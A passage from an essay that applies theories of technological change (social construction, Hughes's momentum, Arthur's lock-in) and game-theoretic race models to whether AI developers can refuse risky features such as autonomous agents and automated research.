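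A determinist could reply that the air tyre really was faster, so it would have won eventually. Pinch and Bijker answer that its speed on the track mattered only because people accepted racing as a test of a bicycle, and they might have cared more about something else. This is half convincing, since people did choose the test, but it does not follow that the tyre would have failed a different one. It also reduced vibration, so riders who wanted comfort had their own reason to buy it. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* attributes the whole design's success to this kind of overlap, because low wheels and air tyres together addressed the safety concerns of women and elderly men and gave racers their speed. A feature that solves problems for several groups is hard to keep out of a design, even if the group it was meant for never wanted it.

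### Missiles, microchips and trends that fulfil themselves

Steady technical trends are harder to explain as the result of argument than bicycles, whose designs varied visibly. In *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie traced the growing accuracy of nuclear missiles through a succession of weapons systems. He concluded that greater accuracy depended on institutions that wanted it, and was not a natural or inevitable result of technical change. A missile aimed at a buried missile silo has to land within a few hundred metres of its target, but one aimed at a city does not. Extreme accuracy was therefore worth its cost mainly to people who planned to attack silos. If they had lost the argument, engineers would have had much less reason to keep improving guidance.

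MacKenzie also pointed out that a predicted trend can fulfil itself. If engineers expect guidance to improve at a certain rate, they make that rate their target. Their funders budget for it, and competitors who have heard the same forecast are afraid to aim lower. The trend then looks natural, although it continued partly because people believed in it.

Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip will double about every two years, is the most famous candidate for a technological trend that runs by itself. The historian of computing Paul Ceruzzi sees it as evidence for determinism because chips kept improving at a similar rate for decades while politics and the economy changed. But chip makers knew the forecast and planned to meet it. From the 1990s the industry published joint roadmaps so that suppliers would know what the next generation of chips required. Progress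 also became more expensive. Fisher and Severini cite economists who found that research in many fields, including chips, now yields less for the same effort, and that research productivity overall halves about every 13 years. If the trend continued only because companies kept spending more on it, it depended on their decisions.

This does not refute Ceruzzi's reading. Any single chip maker that stopped spending would have fallen behind and lost customers, so the competitive pressure Dafoe describes could explain the spending as well as shared belief could. Belief also could not have produced doublings that physics ruled out. Moore's law probably needed physical room for improvement, competition, and a shared forecast that rivals used to set their pace.

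Moore's Law has since become a model for predictions about AI. Fisher and Severini trace this habit from the futurist Ray Kurzweil to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2021 of a "Moore's Law for everything". Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but thinks that a new one always takes over and that overall progress keeps accelerating. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks overall progress will level off too. Past data cannot easily settle who is right, because a curve that eventually levels off looks, early on, much like one that never does. Anyone who extends the curve also assumes that people will keep paying for the next step.

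### Power, and whether the thing works

The main complaint about Pinch and Bijker's method is that it treats society as groups bargaining on equal terms, when some groups never get to take part. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, credit Langdon Winner with identifying this assumption. Bijker later advised researchers to find the relevant groups by asking a few participants who else mattered. Klein and Kleinman reply that participants may not mention the people who were shut out, and may not know what kept them out. They also compare the 1984 history of the bicycle with the one Bijker published in 1995. The second gives manufacturers a much larger role and also covers Parliament and advertising, so the method does not guarantee a complete list of groups.

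Klein and Kleinman also object that Bijker reports who won without explaining why. In his history of electric lighting, he writes that its patents put the Edison Company in a strong position, but he does not ask why a patent strengthens its owner, or why some companies can defend their patents and others cannot. They would start with the formal and informal "rules of play" that give some people more resources than others before any argument over design begins.

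Bijker partly answers this criticism with the idea of a technological frame, which is the set of goals, theories, rules of thumb and testing procedures that a group shares. A frame helps explain why some designs never occur to the engineers who work within it. Klein and Kleinman call this an important first step but find his treatment of power late and vague. Other work suggests that the method can account for power if the researcher looks for it. In a 1996 study of cars in the countryside, Kline and Pinch found that men, who were by custom considered the technical experts, adapted cars as mobile sources of mechanical power, while women were left out of the redesign.

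The objection makes the claim that people shape technology less comforting, but it does not refute it. If a handful of companies with most of the computing power decide what AI becomes, an engineer who disagrees with them is not much better off than under determinism. The engineer can still argue with them, though, and legislators can change the rules those companies must follow.

Another weakness is the method's test of whether a design works. As Klein and Kleinman describe Bijker's view, design stops when the relevant groups accept that the artefact works for them, whether or not it works in some objective sense. This may explain well why people stop arguing, but it is a poor guide to danger. A cyclist who believed the Facile's advertisement could still go over the handlebars. Likewise, if everyone agreed that an AI agent was safe, the argument would end without the agent becoming any less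 dangerous. The method also provides no way to measure how large an advantage a feature gives, which matters a great deal for predicting whether a refusal will last.

### What different groups want from AI

Applying the method to AI means asking who wants which kind of system and why. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifesto-style texts from three camps, represented by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to develop as fast as possible; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on harm to marginalised people. The table adds some of the companies and users who want particular products.

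| Group | What they want | What they count as the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that automate work, such as Mechanize | Agents that do whole jobs | A tool still needs a person to operate it |
| AI laboratories, as users of their own systems | Agents that write code and run experiments | Research goes no faster than the staff can work |
| Users of personal agents such as OpenClaw | An agent connected to their messages | Routine tasks take up their time |
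| Workers who fear replacement | Assistants that make them more productive | Employers may prefer agents to people |
| Biologists who use AlphaFold | A narrow tool | They need the structure of a protein |
| MIRI | An international halt to superintelligence, or strict control of it | People could lose control of systems with goals of their own |
| Andreessen | More technology and less regulation | Stagnation |
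| DAIR | Technology that communities have helped to design, or none | AI reinforces existing inequality |

These groups would disagree about even a simple button that lets a person approve each action. A company that wants to do without the worker would see the button as an expense. Someone who lets an agent handle their money may refuse to use the agent without the button. MIRI's staff would expect little from it once a system can outthink the person pressing it, and DAIR's would first want to know who had asked for the agent. This is the interpretive flexibility that Pinch and Bijker found in the high-wheeler bicycle, where a feature that attracted one group was a hazard to another.

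Self-improvement has developed somewhat as the air tyre did, because it comes partly as a by-product of the programming skill that customers pay for. An engineer who objects to it therefore has to argue with people who do not think they are buying it. Benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies compare their models, have a role like that of the race track. A system that stops to ask permission gets no credit for doing so on a test that counts only finished tasks, so the choice of test favours some groups' idea of a good agent over others'.

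The groups in the table have very unequal power, as Winner would point out. Mechanize and the laboratories can build what they want, while workers and DAIR have to persuade somebody else or get a law passed. The groups are also less uniform than they look in the table. Oldenburg and Papyshev read a single text for each of their camps, and many people who worry about extinction disagree with MIRI.

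They did find that all three texts treat the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the remedy each text proposes. MIRI expects catastrophe, and Andreessen expects prosperity if governments don't interfere. Even DAIR, which insists that people can decline to build things, expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist.

### The belief that AI is inevitable

Fisher and Severini argue that the belief that advanced AI is inevitable creates pressure to build it first. They compared the published arguments of people who expect AI to transform society with those of sceptics, going back to early writers on the "singularity", a point at which technological progress would transform human life beyond recognition. One of these writers, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first, because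 the winner would gain so much. Fisher and Severini reverse his argument, writing that if general AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from interpreting texts, not from measuring anyone's behaviour. To show that the belief speeds companies up, a researcher would have to find companies that faced similar competition but held different beliefs, then compare what they spent or how long they tested their models. The argument also gives limited help to a company that stops believing, because its rivals may still believe, and their haste is as much of a threat as it would be if the belief were true.

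Politicians can hold the belief too. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people testified, many of them from technology companies. Leach found that speakers repeatedly described AI as unstoppable. William Dally of the chip company NVIDIA said the genie was "already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, compared the industry to a gold rush and said he did not expect a pause, although two of the expert witnesses had signed a letter calling for one. Industry witnesses described AI as impossible to stop but also as so fragile that heavy regulation might stifle it, which Leach considers a contradiction.

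Leach believes that the industry taught the senators to think this way, but the hearings are weak evidence for that. Senator Cory Booker used the image of the genie in the first hearing and Dally in the third, so Booker cannot have got it from Dally's testimony. Leach presents representative quotations but does not count how often each view came up or compare the hearings with what the same senators had said before. Blumenthal's remark may also have been a shrewd forecast of what Congress would do. The transcripts cannot show whether a pause would have worked if Congress had wanted one.

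In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) examines how the wording of two essays about the future by company leaders supports their companies' authority. The essays, both from the autumn of 2024, are Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Altman places AI after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, as if it were simply the next in the series, and sums up years of contested research and investment in the words "deep learning worked". Barkett argues that such phrases make the decisions of particular companies look like the course of history.

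The case is stronger for Altman than for Amodei. Amodei's passage about where humanity "was already headed" concerns democracy and the rule of law, and he qualifies it with "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Barkett thinks the essays resemble each other because the two companies are in a similar position, but concedes that imitation may be part of the reason. Two essays are too few to separate these explanations. Barkett also says that the analysis contains no evidence about whether readers were persuaded. A writer who uses all of these devices can still be right about what is coming.

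### What social construction predicts

Pinch and Bijker's followers should expect that whether developers arrive at the same feature independently depends on whom they serve. Companies that sell to the same customers and compete on the same benchmarks will tend to build similar agents, whether or not they copy one another. Developers with similar computing power but different users, such as a hospital service and a maker of programming tools, should use that power differently. If teams with very different users and funders all turned to highly autonomous agents as soon as they had the computing power, that would be strong evidence against social construction.

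Agents should also vary considerably in form from group to group while the argument is open. An agent for banks might ask permission often and one for hobbyists hardly ever. The variety should shrink as closure approaches, as determinists also expect, but the cheapest or most capable agent need not win. A slower, more closely supervised agent could become standard wherever cautious customers, insurers or regulators have enough influence to decide how agents are judged. Lasting differences between countries or industries that use equally good models would be evidence for this.

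A refusal should last as long as an influential group still sees the feature as a problem, and fail when that group loses its influence or changes its mind, perhaps because a company's advertising has persuaded it that the feature is safe or has presented the feature as the answer to a different need. The timing could therefore help distinguish this account from Dafoe's. If companies abandon a refusal as soon as a rival starts taking their customers, while their engineers, remaining customers and regulators are as worried as before, competition better explains the collapse. Social construction is the better explanation if they hold out against a successful rival for years and give in only after the worry has faded.

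## Technological momentum: the case that freedom to choose shrinks as a system grows

Thomas Hughes thought social construction explains young technical systems fairly well and determinism explains old ones, because more jobs, money and habits come to depend on a system as it grows. If Hughes was right, engineers can leave out a dangerous feature fairly easily when it is new, but each year of use makes it harder to remove, even if no competitor threatens them.

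Hughes introduced technological momentum in a 1969 article on the German chemical industry, reworked it in *Networks of Power*, his 1983 history of electrification, and returned to it in a 1994 essay. Shields (2007) traces the idea through all three in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems* and finds that Hughes developed it in a full historical narrative only twice, for gasoline made from coal and for electric power.

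### Gasoline from coal

In his 1969 article, Hughes tried to explain why IG Farben, the giant German chemical company, worked so willingly with the Nazis. Prosecutors at Nuremberg had used a 1933 contract for synthetic gasoline to support a charge that Farben's officials conspired with the regime. The tribunal did not uphold the charge. Hughes accepted that some officials may have collaborated, but he thought the company's technology had also pushed it towards the contract.

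His story begins with BASF, a firm that later became part of Farben. During the First World War, BASF made ammonia on a huge scale by combining nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure. This left it with a large plant at Leuna and a staff of engineers and chemists who were skilled in high-pressure chemistry and wanted new problems to apply it to. They found one in a 1913 patent by the chemist Friedrich Bergius, who had made liquid fuel by adding hydrogen to coal under pressure, a process called hydrogenation. According to *1927 / Kohlehydrierung*, a page of BASF's company history, the firm's chemist Matthias Pier worked out how to do this on an industrial scale. Germany had plenty of coal but very little oil, and *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry* (Stranges, 1984) describes a national effort to make sure the country never ran out of petroleum.

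Farben started building a gasoline plant at Leuna in 1926, and the first tank car of fuel left the site in 1927. The plant was producing 70,000 tons a year by late 1929, which disappointed executives, and 100,000 by 1931. Then the Depression ruined the market, and Farben had few buyers for the fuel. It still had an expensive plant, a staff with specialised skills, and several managers who had risen through their work on hydrogenation and regarded the process as their own.

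In 1932, while the Nazi press was attacking the synthetic oil programme, two Farben officials went to see Hitler. He assured them that the attacks would stop and that he would support the programme, according to a Nuremberg record reproduced by the Mazal Library. In December 1933, with Hitler in power, the economics ministry guaranteed Farben a price and a volume of sales for the fuel. Science History Institute's *Not Counting Chemistry* credits the hydrogenation works, which made the fuel, with keeping Germany in the war.

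Hughes concluded that the technology "hung heavily" on the company and contributed to its decision to cooperate with an extremist party. This is plausible but hard to prove. Money already spent on a factory is gone whether or not it keeps running, so a purely calculating board would have looked only at future costs and income. A guaranteed price during a depression would have tempted such a board too, even without any attachment to Leuna. Hughes's account is better at explaining why Farben still had a gasoline programme to offer Hitler in 1932, after several disappointing years in which it might have given up.

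### What gives a system momentum

In the 1969 article the technology itself seems to drive the company, and at least one historian, Eugene Ferguson, read it as close to determinism. By 1983 Hughes attributed the momentum instead to the whole system, which for electricity includes generators and cables but also utility companies, banks, regulators and university departments. He compared the system to a moving body. Its mass is its machines and structures, its velocity is its rate of growth, and its direction is the goals that people built it to serve.

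According to the 1994 essay, such a system is hard to redirect because people acquire skills that are useful only within it, companies buy special-purpose machines and put up enormous structures, and organisations develop a bureaucracy to run it. For example, the dam at Muscle Shoals in Alabama kept attracting projects suited to it because it already existed. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) gives another reason, drawn from Hughes's biography of the inventor Elmer Sperry. Sperry rarely found a manufacturer willing to abandon a product in which it had invested skill and capital, so he often had to found a company to make his new device.

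None of this makes a system's early form inevitable. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) notes that Edison built on direct current but the industry eventually chose alternating current, and that direct current might have worked with enough engineering effort. Cities with access to the same equipment also built very different networks. Chicago and Berlin relied on a few large power stations, while greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies.

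British engineers were as competent as their rivals, so Hughes looked for the cause in Parliament. Laws passed from 1882 kept electricity supply within the boundaries of parishes and other local authorities, some of them medieval in origin, because local governments could not have regulated or bought up a network that crossed their borders. As a result, electricity in London was expensive, and people there used little of it compared with other large cities. In the 1980s Hughes told an interviewer for American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve* that this was a culture defending itself against a technology at odds with its values. The restrictions lasted for decades, until Parliament approved a national grid in 1926. So people can keep a technology in a less efficient form for a long time if they act early and accept the drawbacks.

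Hughes placed momentum between the two rival theories because each seemed to fit one stage of a system's history. EBASCO, a holding company that controlled many American electric utilities in the 1920s, was at first shaped mostly by its surroundings and later did much to shape them. He thought only an event as large as the Great Depression could break the power of such a company. Elsewhere he mentions smaller shocks, such as the petrol shortages that changed car design and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, which set back nuclear power.

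Political pressure can change a large system even without a catastrophe. Hughes himself noted that car makers had to respond to public demands for lower pollution and better mileage. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, add that social and regulatory movements, combined with technical change, have redirected large systems, and that even mature ones can lose out completely, as electric streetcars did in the United States. These changes asked different amounts of people, since drivers kept their cars while streetcar passengers had to use other ways to travel. Someone who wants to remove agency from AI should therefore ask whether customers would see the change as a modification to the product, like a cleaner exhaust on a car, or as the loss of the product itself.

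### Collingridge's dilemma

Acting early is difficult because people cannot foresee the harm a technology will do while it is still young and easy to change. By the time the harm is plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). One of his examples is a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with the motor car was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

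Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much. He advised people to prefer technologies that they could correct later, and to keep alternatives available so that a mistake would not be permanent. *Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's theory, suggests another option for countries that industrialise late. They can study how cars led to the spread of suburbs and the loss of public transport in American cities before they build the same system. This helps less with AI, because rich and poor countries are adopting agents at nearly the same time and nobody has a finished example to study.

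The dilemma does not fit AI perfectly, because the dangers are foreseeable, but it is hard to get people to agree about them in time. I. J. Good wrote about machines designing better machines in 1965, long before anyone could build one, so people have had far more warning about self-improvement than the royal commission had about traffic. But warnings are easier to dismiss than accidents. A company asked to give up revenue now will want evidence of harm, and the most convincing evidence will come from systems already in wide use.

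### How early luck can settle a contest

The economist W. Brian Arthur built a mathematical model of something similar to Hughes's momentum, best known from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). In the model, two technologies compete, and each becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. This can happen because makers learn from experience or because users benefit from one another. For instance, a railway gains more from a track gauge if connecting railways use it too, as *Path Dependence* explains.

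Suppose half of all adopters value design A at 10 and design B at 8, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Each earlier adopter of a design adds 0.5 to its value. People arrive in random order and choose whichever design is worth more to them at that moment. If the two are worth the same, they choose the one they originally valued at 10.

At first everyone picks their favourite. If A gets ahead by *d* adopters, its value relative to B rises by 0.5*d*. A person who started out preferring B loses 2 by picking A, so the two designs are equal for them at a lead of four, and A is better at a lead of five. From then on everyone picks A, and the lead keeps growing.

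Until that point, the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. It takes 25 adopters on average for one design to get five ahead (the square of the lead), which decides the contest, and the winner is a matter of luck. A design that is two ahead already has a 70 percent chance of winning.

Reversing the result is cheap at first but gets more expensive as A's lead, *d*, grows. To win back the people who originally preferred B, a government has to pay each of them 0.5*d* − 2, which is 0.5 at a lead of 5 and 10.5 at a lead of 25. Even with these payments, people who preferred A from the start will still choose it, so B will not reliably catch up. To win them over too, the government would have to pay each of them 14.5 at a lead of 25.

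In this example neither design is better overall, so it hardly matters which one wins. Now suppose that each adopter of B adds 1 instead of 0.5, which makes B far better in the long run. One time in 32, the first five adopters will all happen to prefer A. The next person then values A at 10.5 or more and B at 10 or less, so A still wins (a few other sequences end the same way). After a hundred adopters, each of whom sensibly chose the design they valued more, A is worth at most 60, whereas B would have been worth at least 108 if they had all chosen it.

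Arthur also shows that expectations can make lock-in more likely, since people who expect a design to win have a reason to adopt it now. His earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, raises doubts about whether economists can predict the winner at all, because small events do not average out.

### How often the worse design wins

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that lasting lock-in to an inferior design could happen but think it is rare. In the 1990s they re-examined the standard examples, including the claim that the QWERTY keyboard survives only because typists already know it, even though August Dvorak designed a better one. They found that a wartime test favouring Dvorak's keyboard was badly controlled and that a 1956 government study found no benefit from retraining typists on it. They also argued that VHS beat Betamax partly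 because its tapes could hold a whole film. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* uses both cases to illustrate momentum, so their criticism matters for Hughes too.

They also argue more generally that if everyone is using an inferior design, somebody can make money by getting them to switch, and that a company that owns the better design can give it away to early customers. In the example above, B's owner could pay the first few people who prefer A a little more than 3 in total to choose B, after which everyone would choose B without being paid.

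But that only works if somebody owns the better design, realises early how good it will become and can charge for it later. A safer AI system may not meet the last condition, because much of the benefit of preventing an accident goes to people who are not customers. A company that subsidised the safer system might therefore never get its money back. Liebowitz and Margolis are probably right that customers seldom put up for long with a product that is much worse for them, but their argument is less reassuring about a product that suits its users and endangers everybody else.

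### How much momentum AI has

By late 2026 a great deal of money depended on AI. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. On 19 November Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press, and finished its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion. Axios reported that investment in the AI build-out was one reason the US government raised its estimate of third-quarter growth to an annual rate of 4.3 percent.

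People had also come to rely on AI in their work. OpenAI reported in November that its median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or more than half a million dollars' worth over a working year. Airbnb and DoorDash were using Chinese models that anyone can download, and two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives warned in a report that removing such models later would take years. The chairs want companies to replace the Chinese models with American ones, so they have a reason to stress how quickly dependence grows. The switch would leave the companies just as dependent on AI.

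Much of this would survive if companies gave up agents or automated research tomorrow.

| What has grown | Its use without agents or automated research | What giving them up would take |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and chips | They can also run chatbots and narrow tools | Some capacity might stand idle |
| Shareholders' expectations | Any source of revenue can meet them | A lower share price, if investors were counting on agents |
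| People who ask chatbots questions | Unchanged | Almost nothing |
| Customers who hand whole tasks to agents | They would need another way to get the work done | Hiring staff or doing the work themselves |
| Research staff at AI companies | They could go back to using chatbots as advisers | Slower research, and relearning skills they no longer practise |

The buildings and chips, which look most like Hughes's dams and power stations, mainly commit the industry to AI in general. They are also less permanent than a dam, because chips go out of date within several years and their owners regularly have to decide what to buy next, which lets them change direction. However, an agent working for hours uses much more computing than a chatbot answering a question, and owners who built for that demand would lose money if it disappeared.

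People are committed to AI agents mostly by how they have arranged their work. A company can take an afternoon to delete the software that turns a model into an agent, but if it has let go of the staff who used to do the job, it cannot get them back that quickly. Consumers are less committed. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Meta's personal agent, Muse, within a month and a half of its launch, and most of them could presumably go back to managing their own email.

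Self-improvement involves far fewer people, nearly all of them at a handful of companies, but they may be the most dependent on it. Anthropic's engineers handed most of their coding over to Claude within about a year and a half, faster than any electric utility changed. Momentum that comes from habits can build far more quickly than momentum that comes from physical infrastructure. It might also fade more quickly, since the engineers still know how to program, though that will be less true of people who join the company now and never learn to work without agents. A regulator who wanted to limit automated research would also have only a few companies to deal with, whereas London's reformers had 65 utilities.

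### Recognising a mature system in time

Hughes's theory is useful to an engineer only if someone can tell when a system is becoming mature. Otherwise the theory is circular, because people call a system mature when nobody has managed to change it, and then use its maturity to explain why nobody could.

The literature is not much help here. Sovacool and colleagues write that scholars have never agreed on a definition of a large technical system, and that its phases overlap. Shields proposes a "momentum profile", which covers how much momentum a system has compared with similar systems and its own past, what goals it is moving towards, and which forces are speeding it up or slowing it down. These are sensible things to examine, but he gives no score above which change becomes impractical. Arthur's model does have an exact threshold, because Arthur knows how much everyone in it values each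 design, which nobody knows for a real technology.

Informed people also misjudge momentum. Hughes thought American utility managers had wrongly assumed that nuclear reactors would fit easily into their established pattern of growth. *Momentum* presents the electricity industry's commitment to huge central generators as an example of a system that could not change course, but solar power has since spread widely, often through the same grids.

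AI exposes another difficulty with Hughes's metaphor of momentum, which covers two different conditions, growing fast and being unable to change. An essay on The Society Pages objects to the word "momentum" because entrenchment often leads to paralysis, and quotes a software engineer complaining that everything new had to build on Windows or other existing products. AI is growing extremely fast, yet its leading companies moved from chatbots to agents within a few years, which is not how Hughes expected a mature system to behave. AI looks mature in size, but it seems to change direction as readily as a young system.

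It makes more sense to ask how hard each feature would be to remove, and to do so before anyone tries. In later work Collingridge listed warning signs of inflexible technology, including large units, long lead times, high capital costs and dedicated infrastructure. Data centres have several of these, but the software around an agent has almost none, so dependence on agents would have to be measured differently. A company could switch them off in one department for a week and record which work stops, how much of it people can still do by hand and how long they take. If it repeated the trial every few months, it would know whether agents were becoming harder to give up, and roughly how fast, while it could still act.

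### Early and late refusals

If Hughes's theory of momentum applies to AI, developers will independently arrive at the same features more often as the industry grows. Early builders of a system have different ideas about what it is for, but later builders face the same "reverse salient", Hughes's term for a lagging part that holds back the rest. For example, when American utilities raised the voltage of their transmission lines, power leaked between the lines, and engineers at Westinghouse, General Electric and Cornell University worked on the problem independently until they solved it. In a company where agents do most of the work, the reverse salient is likely to be human checking of that work. The theory therefore predicts that companies that rely heavily on agents will look for ways to reduce checking even if no rival has done so, while companies that use few agents will feel little need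 to. If both kinds of company cut back on checking at the same rate, competition or fashion would be a better explanation than momentum.

The form of agents should depend on who builds them, and early differences between them should last unusually long. Dafoe would expect competition to eliminate a costly difference, and social constructionists would expect it to last as long as an influential group cares about it. Hughes's followers should expect some differences to outlast the concern that produced them, because by then contracts, training and equipment all depend on them. This could help safety. If banks or hospitals adopt agents that keep full records and ask for approval, and then organise their departments around those agents, the safeguards will be expensive to remove too. The variety should eventually shrink, as London's did, but that could take decades.

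A refusal should be much easier to keep up if it comes before people depend on the feature. The same company, with the same rivals and equally worried engineers, might manage to refuse a new feature but fail to give up an old one. An agreement with competitors would help less with the old one. It would count heavily against Hughes if early refusals collapsed as often as late ones, or if a series of companies, without being forced by an accident, a shortage or a new law, gave up features their staff and customers had relied on for years.

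## When refusal survives competition: a simple model and the record of earlier technologies

Competition can push developers to adopt a feature they would all rather do without, yet people have also left many valuable technologies unused. A small example with invented numbers helps explain how both can happen.

### Two companies and one risky feature

Suppose two companies sell similar AI systems and each earns 10. Either could add a risky feature. A company that adopts it alone takes 4 from its rival, because some customers switch. Every adoption also costs each company 1.5 in expected harm, for example from a scandal that frightens customers away from the whole industry. The table gives one company's earnings.

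| | Its rival refuses | Its rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| The company refuses | 10 | 4.5 |
| The company adopts | 12.5 | 7 |

If only one company adopts, it earns 10 + 4 − 1.5 = 12.5 and its rival earns 10 − 4 − 1.5 = 4.5. If both adopt, neither takes customers from the other, but each suffers the harm of both adoptions and earns 10 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 7.

A company earns 2.5 more by adopting, whatever its rival does. So both adopt and get 7 each, although they would have got 10 each if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The 2.5 is the 4 at stake with the rival minus the 1.5 of harm that the adopter does to itself, so a company gains by adopting exactly when the amount at stake exceeds its own share of the harm. Harm to anyone else doesn't affect the decision. Even if each adoption also did 100 worth of damage to the public, both companies would still adopt unless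 a court made them pay for it.

A close substitute can make refusal the better choice. Suppose a safer feature gives customers most of what they want, so that adding the risky one takes only 1 in earnings from the rival. If the rival refuses, a company earns 10 by refusing and 9.5 by adopting. If the rival adopts, the company earns 7.5 by refusing and 7 by adopting.

An enforced penalty of 3 for each adopter has the same effect. A company that adopts alone earns 9.5, as before, and a company whose rival has adopted earns 4.5 by refusing and 4 by adopting too. Any penalty above 2.5 would work if it were certain. If regulators catch only half of the adopters, the penalty has to be more than 5.

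A promise with no penalty for breaking it achieves nothing in this example, because a company earns more by adopting even if it fully trusts its rival to refuse. That changes if the first adoption does most of the harm, as it might if a single dangerous system could cause a disaster. If the first adoption costs each company 5 and the second adds no further cost, a company that adopts alone earns 9, so it would rather refuse as long as its rival does. But once its rival has adopted, it earns 1 by refusing and 5 by adopting too. Each company wants to do whatever the other does, so they need reliable information about each other more than they need penalties.

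The example leaves out any new value the feature creates. If each adopter also earned 4 from new customers, both companies would end up with 11 by adopting and would not want an agreement. Pressure to refuse would then have to come from outside the industry.

### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The paper calls *e* enmity, and it measures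 how much a team minds losing. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

The trade-off is simplest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Each of *n* teams then wins with probability 1/*n*. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/*μ*. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, which loses it ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so each team chooses that level of safety, or full safety if that exceeds 1.

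Safety therefore falls as rivals multiply or dislike one another more, and rises when skill matters more than cutting corners. For *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra rivals usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Knowing each other's capabilities is dangerous in this model partly because two teams that know they are evenly matched will both cut corners to get ahead.

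That result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They find that when a small lead does not guarantee victory, rivals gain less by cutting corners, and it becomes safer for them to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country was producing missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By 1961, American officials had learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles, while the United States had about 40. The example shows a country hurrying to catch up with a rival that was actually behind, but it fits the model only loosely because much of that race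 was about building more of a known weapon.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the bitterest rivals consider a disaster no worse than losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets even such rivals fear a catastrophe more than defeat. In its model, two states can each pause work on superintelligence or race towards it with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the states consider a catastrophe only moderately bad, both race. If they consider it bad enough, each pauses out of self-interest. In between, under some conditions each would pause only if the other did, as in the example where the first adoption does all the harm. Under other conditions, the leader pauses while the weaker state tries to overtake it. The states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level.

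Two of the seven co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. The hopeful conclusion also depends heavily on what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls to show that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous, but these are weak evidence about whether a president or a general would consider a possible catastrophe worse than a rival's victory.

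*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related objection to treating the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. In the two-company example, neither company can change its rival's best choice. But a government that expects its rival to respond this way has a further reason for restraint.

Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model also choose only once and cannot react to one another, whereas a race takes place over time. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep advancing a technology until they decide to stop for good. The further the leader goes, the greater the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If another year of work would raise all of a firm's future profits by 5 percent but carries a 3 percent risk of disaster, the firm continues. Once the yearly risk rises above 5 percent, it would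 rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at that point at the latest, because whoever stops first knows that the other will follow. If they find out slowly, or if each seriously doubts that its rival is rational, both may continue until the disaster happens. Faster detection does not always help, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt each firm to let the other stop first.

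In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said publicly that they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. If they meant it, their situation is closer to the case where firms need assurance than to the case where firms need penalties. But firms in this model stop only when the risk outweighs their own profits. The public might want them to stop much earlier, and Fudenberg and Koh show that even a monopolist would do some development before stopping.

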